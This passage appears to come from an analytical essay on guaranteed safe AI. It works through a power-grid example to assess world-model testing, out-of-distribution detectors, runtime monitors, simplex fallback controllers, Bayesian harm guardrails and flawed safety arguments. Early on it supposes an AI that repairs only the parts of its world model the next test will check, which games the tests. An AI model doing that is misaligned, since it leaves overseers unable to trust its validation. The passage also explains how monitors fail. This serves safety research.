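Gumbau Mezquita's preprint also has a broader result about proof. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. From a version of this theorem for self-modifying programs, the preprint concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. That seems too strong. A program that switches forever between two controllers, both proved safe, never stops changing, yet a short proof can show that it stays safe. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that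 gives the right answer for every program, but the gatekeeper only needs one that never approves a false proof, even if it rejects some safe plans.

The preprint does discuss systems that must supply a proof before acting. If such a system stops after each change until it has a new certificate, it no longer acts while the certificate is pending. The preprint says this solves the problem of delay but gives no general assurance about the next change. Weekly permission has the same limit, because this week's proof doesn't establish that next week's plan will have one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that it is an empirical question whether any particular system falls into the gap.

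The result applies more directly if an AI revises the world model between stages and knows which tests come next. Such an AI could repair only the parts of the model that the next test will cover and leave the rest wrong, either out of dishonesty or because it has learned to pass the tests. The operator can make this harder by freezing the model before choosing the tests and keeping the choice secret.

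## Can a monitor tell when the world model no longer applies?

The operator can keep checking the world model after the last staged test. Before a plan runs, software can estimate whether the plan's predicted course leaves the tested range, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. This check has to rely on predictions from the model in doubt. Once the plan is running, a runtime monitor can compare the model's predictions with instrument readings, but those readings arrive only after the plan has started to act.

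### Checking a plan before it runs

A detector scores each situation in the plan's predicted course for unfamiliarity and rejects the plan if a score exceeds a threshold. Common scores use one of three measures:

- **Likelihood:** a separate model learns how probable different situations are in the recordings, and a low probability counts as unfamiliar.
- **Distance:** the detector finds the most similar recorded situations and measures how far they are from the predicted one.
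- **Disagreement:** several separately trained models predict the same step, and a wide spread suggests that the data didn't settle the answer.

Engineers usually set the threshold using familiar data that they held back. To accept at least 90% of familiar situations, for example, they could score 99 of them and use the 90th-lowest score as the threshold. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this threshold limits how often the detector rejects familiar situations but doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar ones it will catch. Even a detector that assigned scores at random would meet the 90% target.

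A simple comparison is enough to catch a plan that takes a quantity past its usual limit, such as to 95% when the limit is 70%. A detector is more useful when a plan keeps every quantity within its usual limits but combines them in a new way. However, the detector has to use the world model to predict the outcome of such a plan.

Suppose the detector looks only at predicted drops in frequency, and the recordings include drops of up to 0.6 hertz. The invented model A predicts a drop of 0.58 hertz at 95%, so the detector accepts the plan as familiar. If model B is right, the real drop is nearly 2.4 hertz.

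Yu and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated vehicle that steers around an obstacle. They trained a world model on drives without collisions. In those drives, the vehicle always steered to avoid the obstacle when it was near, so the model learned little about what other steering would do. It predicted almost the same result for a dangerous turn as for a safe one, so detectors could accept the dangerous turn.

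They also prove that this must happen under certain conditions. Suppose an action differs from a recorded one by d, and the model predicted the recorded action's result perfectly. Each unit of d changes the real result by at least m, but changes the model's prediction by at most L, which is smaller than m. The detector's score changes by at most K per unit change in the prediction, and the recorded action scored γ below the threshold. As long as these limits hold, the detector accepts every action with d up to γ/(KL), even though the model's error is at least (m − L)d. The less the model's prediction responds to a change in the action, the larger the errors the detector can miss.

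Yu and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to respond more strongly to changes in action. They tested it with a controller that steered at random, using each detector to veto unfamiliar commands. The figures are the share of trips that succeeded, from 200 simulated trips and 50 with a real robot:

| Score | Simulation, ordinary model | Simulation, retrained model | Real robot, ordinary model | Real robot, retrained model |
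|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 91% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Distance | 60% | 80% | 24% | 38% |
| Disagreement | 38% | 44% | 15% | 75% |

Disagreement did worst with the ordinary models, although planners often use it to penalize uncertainty. The models shared a blind spot, so they sometimes agreed more as the steering moved further from the data. Retraining helped every detector, but it doesn't guarantee correct predictions about unfamiliar actions.

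A stricter threshold reduces failures but also blocks useful actions. In another of their experiments, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar actions, the arm failed in 8.5% of 1,000 attempts and left 0.7% unfinished. At 90%, it failed in 4.7% and left 5.3% unfinished. At 80%, it still failed in 4.6% and left 15.7% unfinished.

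### When unfamiliar things look normal

Likelihood did best in those experiments, but it has a known weakness. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick and colleagues found that image models could assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar kinds of images than to the kind they were trained on. One reason, according to Ward, Ho and colleagues in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), is that some of these models mainly learn how neighbouring pixels relate rather than what the image shows.

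Likelihood can also mislead when a grid sensor sticks at exactly 50 hertz. If 50 hertz is the most probable reading at any moment, an unbroken run of such readings could get a higher likelihood than any real recording. But an engineer would immediately suspect the sensor, because the frequency of a working grid always fluctuates a little.

A better score can't always solve the problem. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) proves that in some settings, such as when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably. If a safe power grid and one close to collapse give the same readings, a detector that uses only those readings can't distinguish them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li et al., 2025) argues that common methods don't measure unfamiliarity itself. Some measure how unsure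 a classifier is about an image's label, but a classifier can be unsure about a familiar image and confident about an unfamiliar one.

A monitor that flags unfamiliar situations can also raise false alarms and miss dangers that look familiar. *ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) tested several ways to predict whether a robot's grasp was about to fail. Two detectors had learned only from successful grasps and flagged anything unusual. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.84 and 0.88 for cups but only 0.28 and 0.33 for boxes. The box scores fell below 0.5 because the detectors tended to rate failed grasps as more normal than successful ones.

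ContactGuard itself uses a world model to predict what the cameras will show just after the gripper closes. A simple classifier then estimates the chance of failure, and the robot stops before touching the object if that chance is too high. In 50 live runs with boxes, it flagged all 22 failures and 7 of the 28 successes. With cups, it flagged 22 of 25 failures and 2 of 25 successes, but with towels it flagged only 76% of the failures.

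That's useful for a robot that can back away and try again. But the classifier was trained on about 250 labelled attempts at each task, including failures, and the operator has no recordings of blackouts at 95% to train one on.

### Comparing predictions with measurements

Once the plan is running, the monitor can check the model directly. A single reading outside the predicted range may be noise, so statisticians use sequential tests, which combine evidence from many readings. A common one, the cumulative sum test, keeps a running total of how far the readings deviate from the predictions.

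Suppose the monitor takes one reading per second and divides each prediction error by its usual standard deviation. It subtracts 0.5 from the result and adds what remains to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever the total turns negative. While the model is right, the errors average zero, so the total keeps returning to zero. If the model starts predicting one standard deviation too low, the total rises by about 0.5 per second until it passes the alarm threshold.

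The operator can choose a higher threshold to get fewer false alarms, but real alarms then come later. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a standard approximation gives these averages:

| Time between false alarms | Delay before a real alarm |
|---|---|
| One hour | 13 seconds |
| One day | 19 seconds |
| One year | 31 seconds |
| One century | 40 seconds |

Combining readings makes detection much faster. A monitor that tested each reading separately, with one false alarm a year, would take about two days to detect the same error. With the cumulative sum, reducing false alarms from one a day to one a year adds only 12 seconds of delay, which is worthwhile if every false alarm forces the grid back to 70%.

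But even 13 seconds is far too long for a fault at 95%, because the inverters have about half a second before the grid starts to disconnect customers. With faster instruments that take 50 independent readings per second, and one false alarm a year, the average delay would still be about 0.8 seconds. An error five times as large would set off the alarm in about a tenth of a second, leaving the backup controller 0.4 seconds to prevent a blackout.

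The monitor is more useful for errors that show up in ordinary operation, long before they matter. But the disturbance in model B appears only when a large power station fails. If that happens five times a year, the monitor gets five relevant readings a year. Even if the operator accepted a false alarm about every 24 years, the monitor would take more than a year on average to detect an error of one standard deviation.

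### What monitors have caught

Ward and colleagues tested a runtime monitor on a two-armed robot that a technician steered remotely to plug in cables at a data centre. They trained a world model only on successful runs, and the monitor raised an alarm when the model's predictions became unusually uncertain. On average, the monitor flagged 95% of failed runs and correctly passed 88% of normal ones. The results are encouraging, but they come from only nine failed runs and seven normal ones.

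Comparing the model's predictions with what happened worked a little less well, catching 87.5% of the failures. Ward and colleagues suggest that a prediction can be right by chance even when the situation is unfamiliar, so a small error is weak evidence that the model still applies.

In one run, the model's uncertainty rose sharply before the robot dropped a cable. The uncertainty returned to normal once the cable had fallen out of view, because an empty gripper was a familiar sight, so checking the monitor only then would not have revealed the failure.

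In a separate simulation, a controller pushed a T-shaped block into a slot. The model's uncertainty generally rose when the researchers reduced the friction under the block or changed its colour. Only the friction change affects how the block moves, so a monitor that relies on this uncertainty may raise alarms over harmless changes. On the grid, a new brand of sensor might trigger a false alarm.

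Ward and colleagues set their alarm threshold using normal runs. In theory this limits the rate of false alarms, but only if later runs resemble those runs. They acknowledge that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in the surroundings can break this assumption. The operator would have the same problem after setting a threshold at 70%, because normal readings at 95% may look quite different.

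Failures may also be harder to detect in longer tasks. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) scored their detector by averaging the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it passed, so guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored 0.94 on simulated tasks of about 250 steps, 0.80 at about 1,500 steps and 0.78 at about 8,600, which would take a controller acting once a second less than two and a half hours. The tasks also differed in other ways, and the scores may be somewhat high because the researchers reported the best of several thresholds. But the researchers plausibly attribute the decline to small deviations that can build up and become irreversible only much later.

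### Falling back while recovery is possible

An alarm is useful only if something safer can take over. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car. They want a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car, or whatever else the AI controls, to a safe state. In their self-driving example, the backup has its own world model, with weaker assumptions about the surroundings. A smaller set of safety rules still applies when the car leaves its planned conditions.

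The backup also has to take over early enough. A car about to hit a wall may not have broken any safety rule yet, even after it is too late to brake. Engineers address this with the simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller runs the system until it might soon cause a safety violation, and a simpler controller then takes over. In the original version, engineers had to prove beforehand that the simpler controller was safe.

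Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed that requirement by checking each fallback plan while the system runs. At every step:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller works out a sequence that starts with this command and is meant to keep the system safe from then on. A car, for example, might pull over and stop.
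3. A checker uses a model of the system to test whether the whole sequence is safe under every disturbance the model allows.
4. If it is, the checker stores the sequence and carries out its first command. If it isn't, or if the check takes too long, the checker carries out the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

Mehmood and colleagues prove by induction that if the system starts with a safe sequence and the checker never accepts an unsafe one, the system always has a safe sequence to fall back on, no matter what either controller proposes. The induction works because the checker only replaces one safe sequence with another. In a simulation with 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, two collided when neural networks flew the planes directly. With the architecture, all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

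Ammann recommends this design in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, partly to answer critics who expect proofs to cover only short periods. The proof only has to show that the backup controller could still recover the system after the next couple of steps, not that the advanced controller will be safe for a year. If recovery would no longer be possible by then, the backup takes over now.

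### "Recoverable" is also a prediction

Suppose the grid's backup controller relies on gas-fired power stations that take ten minutes to start, and batteries supply the power until then. The advanced controller may use the batteries but must leave at least ten minutes' supply. On an unusually cold night, the stations take 14 minutes to start, so the batteries can run out four minutes too early even though the checker approved every command.

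Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that checking a sequence under uncertain conditions requires an accurate model of the system. They consider this reasonable because conventional control theory requires one too. That's fair for aircraft whose motion engineers understand well. At 95%, however, this requirement raises the original question again, because the operator needs to know whether the model correctly predicts the way back.

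The design does make that question easier to answer. A model of the recovery has to be right for minutes instead of a year, and the operator can test parts of it on any ordinary day by starting the gas stations and timing them. The recovery ends at 70%, where the model has a good record, but it begins at 95%, where few rotors are turning and nobody has seen the backup controller work. If the checker uses the same world model as the original proof, one missing effect could make both the plan and the recovery look safe. A separate model for the backup would reduce this risk.

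Ammann uses Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot to show that a simplified model can be good enough. The robot learned to play entirely in a simulation based on real data. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was the hardest part to model, and the developers approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. Nobody has proved a limit on its error, but Ammann suggests that a runtime monitor could detect when the real ball deviates from the model's prediction and switch to a backup controller.

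A late alarm does little harm in table tennis. If the ball leaves the bat at the wrong angle, the monitor detects the error only after the shot, but the robot loses at most a point and can play the next ball more cautiously. On a power grid, a late alarm may mean a blackout. If the operator has already demolished the gas-fired power stations, the harm is permanent and the alarm comes too late to prevent it.

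### Is monitoring pointless if there is a guarantee?

In a comment on Ammann's post, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea but says it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". If a proof ensured that the grid was safe, nobody would need to monitor it.

The post had already answered that the monitor guards against differences between the world model and the world by checking the model, which the proof takes for granted. The Safeguarded AI programme's revised thesis similarly describes monitoring as "defense-in-depth", an extra layer of protection. Monitoring also has support beyond these proposals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) includes runtime assurance and the ability to interrupt an AI among ten principles for managing AI agents.

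This answers the charge of pointlessness, but Hatfield-Dodds is right that the word "guarantee" overstates what the proof provides. Another commenter, who works on guaranteed safe AI, considers the approach one imperfect layer of protection among several and concedes that this makes "guaranteed" a misnomer.

If safety depends partly on the monitor, the risk calculation should include the monitor's failures. Suppose the world model's error at 95% could add one in 100 to the yearly probability of a blackout. Suppose also that the monitor catches 95% of dangerous errors, about as many as Ward and colleagues' monitor did, and that the backup controller always succeeds after an alarm. The added probability is still about one in 2,000, five times the specification's entire limit of one in 10,000. To meet that limit, the monitor and the backup together would have to prevent 99% of these blackouts,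 even if the calculated risk in the proof were zero. Nobody could measure that success rate at 95% without running the grid at that level.

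## What besides testing could justify trust in untested conditions?

If the operator can't test the world model at 95%, they need some other reason to expect it to hold there. Dalrymple and colleagues sort world models into six levels, according to how much safety each would provide if people managed to build it. The levels also differ in the evidence they would need for a novel action:

| Level | World model | What would have to support a novel action |
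|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the AI's training data | A resemblance to the training data, which a novel action lacks |
| 1 | A simulator learned from data that nobody can read | Tests under the new conditions, since nobody can see how it would extrapolate |
| 2 | A learned collection of causal theories, which people check by seeing whether it takes known scientific models seriously enough | A reason to think the collection includes a theory that is right about the new conditions |
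| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Experts who know which mechanisms matter under the new conditions |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics | Laws that still hold there, and a correct description of what the laws are applied to |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | Nothing |

A Level 5 guarantee holds in every possible world, so it can't establish much about any particular one. The operator could prove that the controller never sends an inverter a command outside a fixed range, but not that the lights will stay on, because that depends on the world.

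Parts of one system can be at different levels. The grid model might come close to Level 4 for power lines, reach Level 3 for inverters, and manage only Level 1 or 2 for customers. Its prediction for 95% depends on all three parts being right.

### Extrapolating from known mechanisms

People who know why something happens can often predict what it will do in untested conditions. Engineers used Newton's laws to steer the first spacecraft to visit Neptune. Such understanding is the best reason to expect a model to work outside its tested range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an extreme version of this approach, which is to build world models that are "sound abstractions" of fundamental physics. Anything the detailed physical system could do next would then have a counterpart among the behaviors the simplified model allows.

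Steve Omohundro and his colleagues think the best theories in physics are completely accurate in some domains, even though physics is unfinished. Omohundro relies on the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the known laws cover everything in ordinary human experience. The laws don't cover extreme places such as black holes and the very early universe. The group would also write into the safety specification that the system must never leave the conditions where the theories are known to be accurate.

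On a grid, that last requirement would be very easy to meet. Running at 95% is new to the engineers, but the currents and voltages are well within what electromagnetism describes. An action can therefore be untested for a particular model but still be covered by the theory that model is based on.

Deriving predictions from the theory is difficult. An exact quantum description of just 300 interacting particles, each with two possible states, generally takes 2^300 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required is immense and propose building the model in layers, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules, molecules as atoms, and atoms as smaller particles. Each layer leaves something out, and a sound model needs a proof that the omission doesn't matter.

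Engineers mostly justify such omissions by experience instead. For example, they often simplify grid equations by ignoring changes faster than a few cycles of the current. This works well when heavy rotors slow the grid's changes, but less well when most of the power comes from inverters, which react much faster. The simplification might therefore fail when inverters supply 95% of the power, even though the laws of physics still hold.

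Physical laws also describe how a system changes from a given starting state, which someone has to supply. An inverter's reaction depends on the program in its memory. If the model has the wrong software version, it will give the wrong answer even if its physics is perfect. Andrew Dickson argues that a proof about the world would need detailed and complete data on these starting conditions. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that only exact predictions need complete data. To show that the frequency stays above some limit, the model only needs to include the real starting state among those it allows for. This reply is good if the resulting range of predictions is narrow enough to be useful.

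In the same post, Nora Ammann accepts that there is a limit to what known physics can cover. She doesn't intend the approach for an AI that could discover and exploit new physical principles by calculation alone. The proposal therefore excludes some of the most superhuman plans imaginable.

### When is a vague prediction still useful?

A model that predicts ranges can be right without being exact. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation if its ranges always include what happens. But uncertainty in one step feeds into the next, so the range can grow until it includes everything.

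Suppose the operator knows the grid's frequency to within 0.01 hertz, and consider three invented systems:

| What happens to the uncertainty at each step | After 12 steps | After 24 steps | Steps until it reaches 1 hertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 1.1 | 0.03 hertz | 0.1 hertz | About 48 |
| Multiplied by 1.5 | 1.3 hertz | 168 hertz | About 11 |
| Multiplied by 0.9, then 0.01 hertz added | 0.07 hertz | 0.09 hertz | Never |

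If the uncertainty grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, it is about 10 times larger after 24 steps. If it grows by a factor of 1.5, it is about 17,000 times larger, and the model can predict the frequency of a 50-hertz grid only to within 168 hertz. That range is correct but too wide to be of any use to the operator. Measuring the starting frequency ten times more precisely would keep the prediction useful for another 24 steps in the first system, but for fewer than six more steps in the second.

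The third system has a controller that corrects deviations. Each step removes a tenth of the uncertainty and adds a little more from weather and demand. The total never exceeds 0.1 hertz, even after a year. Proofs about long periods are therefore possible for systems designed to be stable, but not for chaotic systems, in which small differences keep growing.

The method of calculation can also add uncertainty that isn't in the system. For example, the possible states might form a square on a chart, which each step turns by 45 degrees without changing its size. A simple method might draw an upright box around the turned square, treat everything in the box as possible, and repeat. The box's sides grow by a factor of about 1.41 at every step, so after 24 steps they are 4,096 times too long. Better methods keep track of the square's direction, but they need more computation, especially with thousands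 of variables.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds thinks useful bounds won't materialise for the problems that matter. In a comment on Ammann's post, he calls the claim that such bounds are feasible "risible" and the whole approach "vaporware". He asks for a demonstration project instead of more papers, even if he loses a bet as a result. Another commenter thinks "vaporware" is unfair because the main proposal was less than a year old and several funded projects were under way.

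Ammann gives the example of guaranteeing that a virus can't infect anyone. Scientists could model whether each pairing of a protein the virus makes with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in. Each calculation would cover a patch of membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. If no pair allows entry, the virus is safe. Critics had said that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole human body, molecule by molecule. Ammann answers that this is necessary only to predict exactly what the virus would do, such as how often a patient would cough. Because the test is cautious, it would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

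This shows how a difficult question can have an easier, more cautious version, but the cautious version can still miss a danger. HIV normally enters a cell by attaching to a protein called CD4 and then to a second protein. A check that paired HIV with one protein at a time could find that neither lets it in alone. Ammann's fuller proposal would probably catch HIV, because it flags anything that binds strongly to human membrane proteins. It would also flag many useful drugs, so Ammann suggests preparing an antibody against each flagged protein and refusing to make a protein only if no antibody could neutralise it. Ammann concedes that this is beyond current abilities.

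Hatfield-Dodds's dismissal seems too sweeping for engineered systems. Dalrymple and colleagues point to existing guarantees that robots avoid collisions and that drones stay within a safe region. But Ammann limits the approach to well-understood domains where chaos doesn't dominate, and excludes problems that depend on individual people's behavior unless their differences average out.

On a grid, they often do average out. If a million households each have a 10% chance of charging a car at a given moment, independently of one another, the total will nearly always be within 1,000 of 100,000. But if everyone notices that electricity is cheap at a certain hour, their choices are no longer independent, and the total could be anything up to a million. The 95% plan would need a bound that allows for this.

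Somebody also has to justify the ranges used in the calculation. Engineers who need a prediction beyond the tested range often plot the model's error in each test, extend the trend to the new conditions and add a margin. This is much better than assuming the error stays the same, but the margin can still be too small. Suppose the operator uses the invented model A when the grid really follows model B, with its extra drop in frequency at high shares. The error would be about 0.0002 hertz at 60% and 0.004 at 70%. A straight line through these points gives an error of about 0.014 hertz at 95%, or 0.14 with a tenfold margin, while the real error would be about 1.8.

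### Can engineers test the parts and add them up?

Engineers can test an inverter, a battery or a power line, even though nobody can test a country's grid at 95%. If each part behaves as the model predicts, they can calculate how the whole grid should behave. In practice, they usually test pairs of devices and then small groups before they trust the calculation for anything large.

For the calculation to be valid, the tests of each part have to include the effects the other parts will have on it. Engineers using formal methods write this requirement as a contract. For example, an inverter's response will stay within certain limits as long as its input voltage stays within a specified range. The whole system is safe if the guaranteed behavior of all the parts together keeps each part within its required conditions. An engineer can check this without building the system.

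Engineers can even use a contract to predict an abrupt change that nobody has seen. Suppose that whenever one inverter wobbles, each inverter close enough to be affected wobbles 2% as much. At 70%, an inverter has 38 such neighbours, and at 95% it has 52. If they all wobble together, then at 70% each round of responses is 38 × 2% = 76% as large as the last, so the disturbance dies away. At 95% each round is 104% as large as the last, so the disturbance grows until something fails. Engineers could calculate the threshold, 50 neighbours, from one laboratory measurement, whereas step-by-step testing might not have revealed it before a blackout.

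But they need to have measured the 2%. A laboratory might test each inverter against a perfectly steady artificial supply to make the results easier to compare. All the inverters would pass, but their combined model would contain no interaction, so the calculation would show a steady grid at any share.

Testing combinations quickly becomes impractical too. A grid with 200 types of device has 19,900 possible pairs and more than 1.3 million sets of three. Engineers can test many of the pairs, but they need a theory to choose which sets of three to test. Covering every pair may not be enough, since in experiments with video models, a model that had seen every pair of object types interact still usually failed on new groups of four.

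Safety engineers face the same problem with fault trees, which Dalrymple and colleagues recommend for calculating risks. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. If engineers assume that two backup systems fail independently, they might calculate a one-in-a-million chance that both fail on a given day. But if a faulty software update disables both on one day in 10,000, the real risk is about 100 times higher. The tests of each system could still be accurate, because the error is in the tree's assumption of independence.

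### Keeping several theories in play

The operator can avoid relying on one model being right by keeping every plausible theory and allowing a plan only if it looks safe under the cautious ones. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain this with a committee of wise people. Each member has a different theory that fits the data, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could be wrong, but if the committee always goes by the member who predicts the most harm, it will never underestimate the danger.

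Some theories are far less plausible than others, so the paper adds a rule for whom to ignore:

1. Start with a prior probability for each theory and update it by Bayes' rule as data arrive.
2. Rank the theories from most to least probable.
3. Keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it.
4. Take the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts.

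Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the list forever. The real risk is then never higher than the calculated one. The proof holds even if conditions change, so it formally covers novel actions. This is much stronger assurance than any number of clean tests at 70% could provide.

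The guarantee requires the true theory to have a prior probability above zero, and the operator to know roughly what that probability is. Suppose the operator considers only models A and B and thinks A is ten times as plausible, which gives B a probability of one in 11. To be 99% sure of keeping B if it is true, the operator has to set α below about 0.0009. B easily stays on the list, and since it predicts a blackout at 95%, the operator rejects the plan.

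This is the right decision if B is true, but a serious mistake if A is true. Such a low α would also keep the theory that every grid collapses above 70%, as long as its probability was at least 0.09%, and so would block even a move to 71%. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, noting that some simple theories might predict harm from harmless actions no matter how much data the AI collects.

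Their experiment shows the trade-off. An AI repeatedly chose among ten slot machines whose payouts depended on a hidden list of ten yes-or-no features. If a payout exceeded a limit, the machine exploded and the game ended. With α close to zero, the safety rule rejected almost every choice, so explosions were rare but the AI earned little. With α close to one, the rule rejected few choices and explosions were common. At values in between, the rule did about as well as averaging the theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

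There were 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at first. A 95% guarantee would therefore require α to be below about 0.00005, which is so low that the AI can hardly do anything. The guarantee also covers only the accuracy of the risk estimate. A rule that used the true risks and allowed choices with up to a 10% risk of explosion still let the AI die frequently, because 25 choices at 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing an explosion.

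Yoshua Bengio's later proposals for a "Scientist AI", which predicts and explains but has no goals of its own, are similarly cautious. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes that the AI stay suitably uncertain about how the world works and act conservatively given that uncertainty. It adds that this requires advances in efficient Bayesian machine learning. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a predictor that estimates the harm from each proposed action, and a guardrail that blocks any action whose estimated harm is too high. They argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically hides dangers.

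However, in their proof, the standard of safety is what the predictor would ideally believe given its data. They say the proof doesn't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards, and they leave honest mistakes from a lack of data out of scope. An honest predictor trained on recordings up to 70% could report that 95% is safe when it isn't. The operator would no longer have to worry that the AI is lying about the grid, but would still need to know whether it is mistaken.

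### Choosing tests on which the theories disagree

A list of rival theories also helps decide what to test next. If two theories predict different results for the 95% plan, they usually differ on what causes those results, and some of those causes may have small effects at 70%. Testing for these effects at 70% can provide evidence about 95% without a test at that level.

Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper gives the relevant formula. If one theory is true, each new observation raises the logarithm of its odds against a rival by a fixed average amount, which depends on how differently the two theories predict that observation. When both predict a bell-shaped spread of the same width σ, with centres a distance d apart, this amount is

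d² / (2σ²).

At 70%, models A and B predict frequency drops that differ by 0.004 hertz after a large power station fails. If the operator buys instruments fine enough to record this difference, but the drops vary for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 0.05 hertz, each failure moves the natural logarithm of the odds between the models by an average of 0.0032. Changing the odds by a factor of about 3,000 requires a total move of 8, which would take 2,500 failures, or 500 years at five failures a year.

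Engineers could instead test the mechanism directly. In model B, inverters disturb one another. At 70%, an engineer could make one inverter produce a small, harmless ripple and measure whether its neighbours respond. Suppose A predicts no response, B predicts a response 2% as large as the ripple, and the measurements have a standard deviation of 1%. Each test then adds an average of 2 to the natural log of the likelihood ratio in favour of the true model, so four tests typically provide as much evidence as the 2,500 failures. If the operator initially thought A ten times as plausible as B, the four tests would typically bring the odds to about 30,000 to one for A if A is true, or 300 to one for B if B is true.

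The operator should choose the test whose predicted result differs most between the theories that predict the plan is safe and those that predict it is unsafe, provided that none of them predicts the test itself is dangerous. Distinguishing between two theories that both predict the plan is safe has little value because it would not change the decision.

This method can reveal far more about untested conditions than repeating the old tests, but it can only compare theories someone has already proposed. A third theory might be that many inverters have a protective setting that disconnects them if the frequency falls faster than 1 hertz per second. At 70%, losing 2% of supply makes the frequency fall at 0.33 hertz per second, which is too slow to trigger the setting. At 95%, the same loss makes it fall at 2 hertz per second, so the inverters would disconnect when the grid needs them. The ripple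 test wouldn't distinguish this theory from A. Someone who thought of the setting could check for it in an afternoon by feeding an artificial fall of 2 hertz per second to a few inverters in a laboratory.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Each of these methods ends with an argument that the plan is safe, and the argument could contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this matters when the claimed risk is tiny. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. A safety report gives only the probability of X if A is true. The full probability is

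P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report concludes that the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion. Its argument looks excellent, so a reader puts the chance that it is flawed at one in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed at one in 1,000 too. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the risk in the report. Lowering the reported risk to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

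Ord and colleagues argue that when the claimed risk is close to zero, doubt about the argument nearly always raises the estimate. A flaw could also mean that the real risk is lower, but there is almost no room below the claimed figure. They accept that their own paper could be mistaken. Even a reader who gives it only a 10% chance of being right should raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

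Serious flaws are not that rare. Journals retract about six in 100,000 biomedical papers, but a statistical model suggests that they would retract between 100 and 1,000 in 100,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff have every reason to be careful, yet about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error.

For the grid, suppose there is a one in 100 chance that the safety argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in ten chance of a blackout each year. This possibility adds one in 1,000 to the yearly risk. Adding the one in 10,000 from the proof brings the total to 11 times the limit.

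Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, the model that applies the theory to a particular case, and the calculations. The gatekeeper's verifier is extremely good at catching errors in the calculations. Suppose the theory has a one in 10,000 chance of being inadequate, and the model and the calculations each have a one in 100 chance of being wrong. Perfect verification of the calculations would reduce the chance of a flaw from about 2% to about 1%, and nearly all of the remaining risk would come from the model.

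The paper about hidden mistakes uses Lord Kelvin as its example of a failed theory. He calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but he didn't know about radioactivity, which also heats the planet. The paper's example of a failed model is the Castle Bravo nuclear test, and it repeats the story that the designers overlooked lithium-7. That story is mistaken if Bates and Chadwick's later recalculations are right that lithium-7 added little to the yield.

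Their main case is particle accelerators. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people worried that it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same matter. An influential safety analysis put the probability below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

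The argument had a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived billions of years of similar natural collisions, but nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers pointed this out. They corrected the argument and arrived at an even lower risk. The original conclusion was fine, but the experts who relied on it had missed the flaw.

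Physicists have claimed even smaller risks. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, a co-author of a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 at a conference. A figure that low can only be the risk assuming the argument is sound. The overall risk could be that low only if the chance of a flaw in the argument were almost as small, and nobody's record of avoiding mistakes could support that.

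Ord and colleagues recommend several ways to make an argument more reliable. Different people can repeat the calculations, and a separate team can try to show that the plan is dangerous. If the model also predicts smaller, more common accidents, people can compare those predictions with what happens. The grid model, for example, should predict how often the frequency dips by 0.2 hertz as well as how often the whole country loses power.

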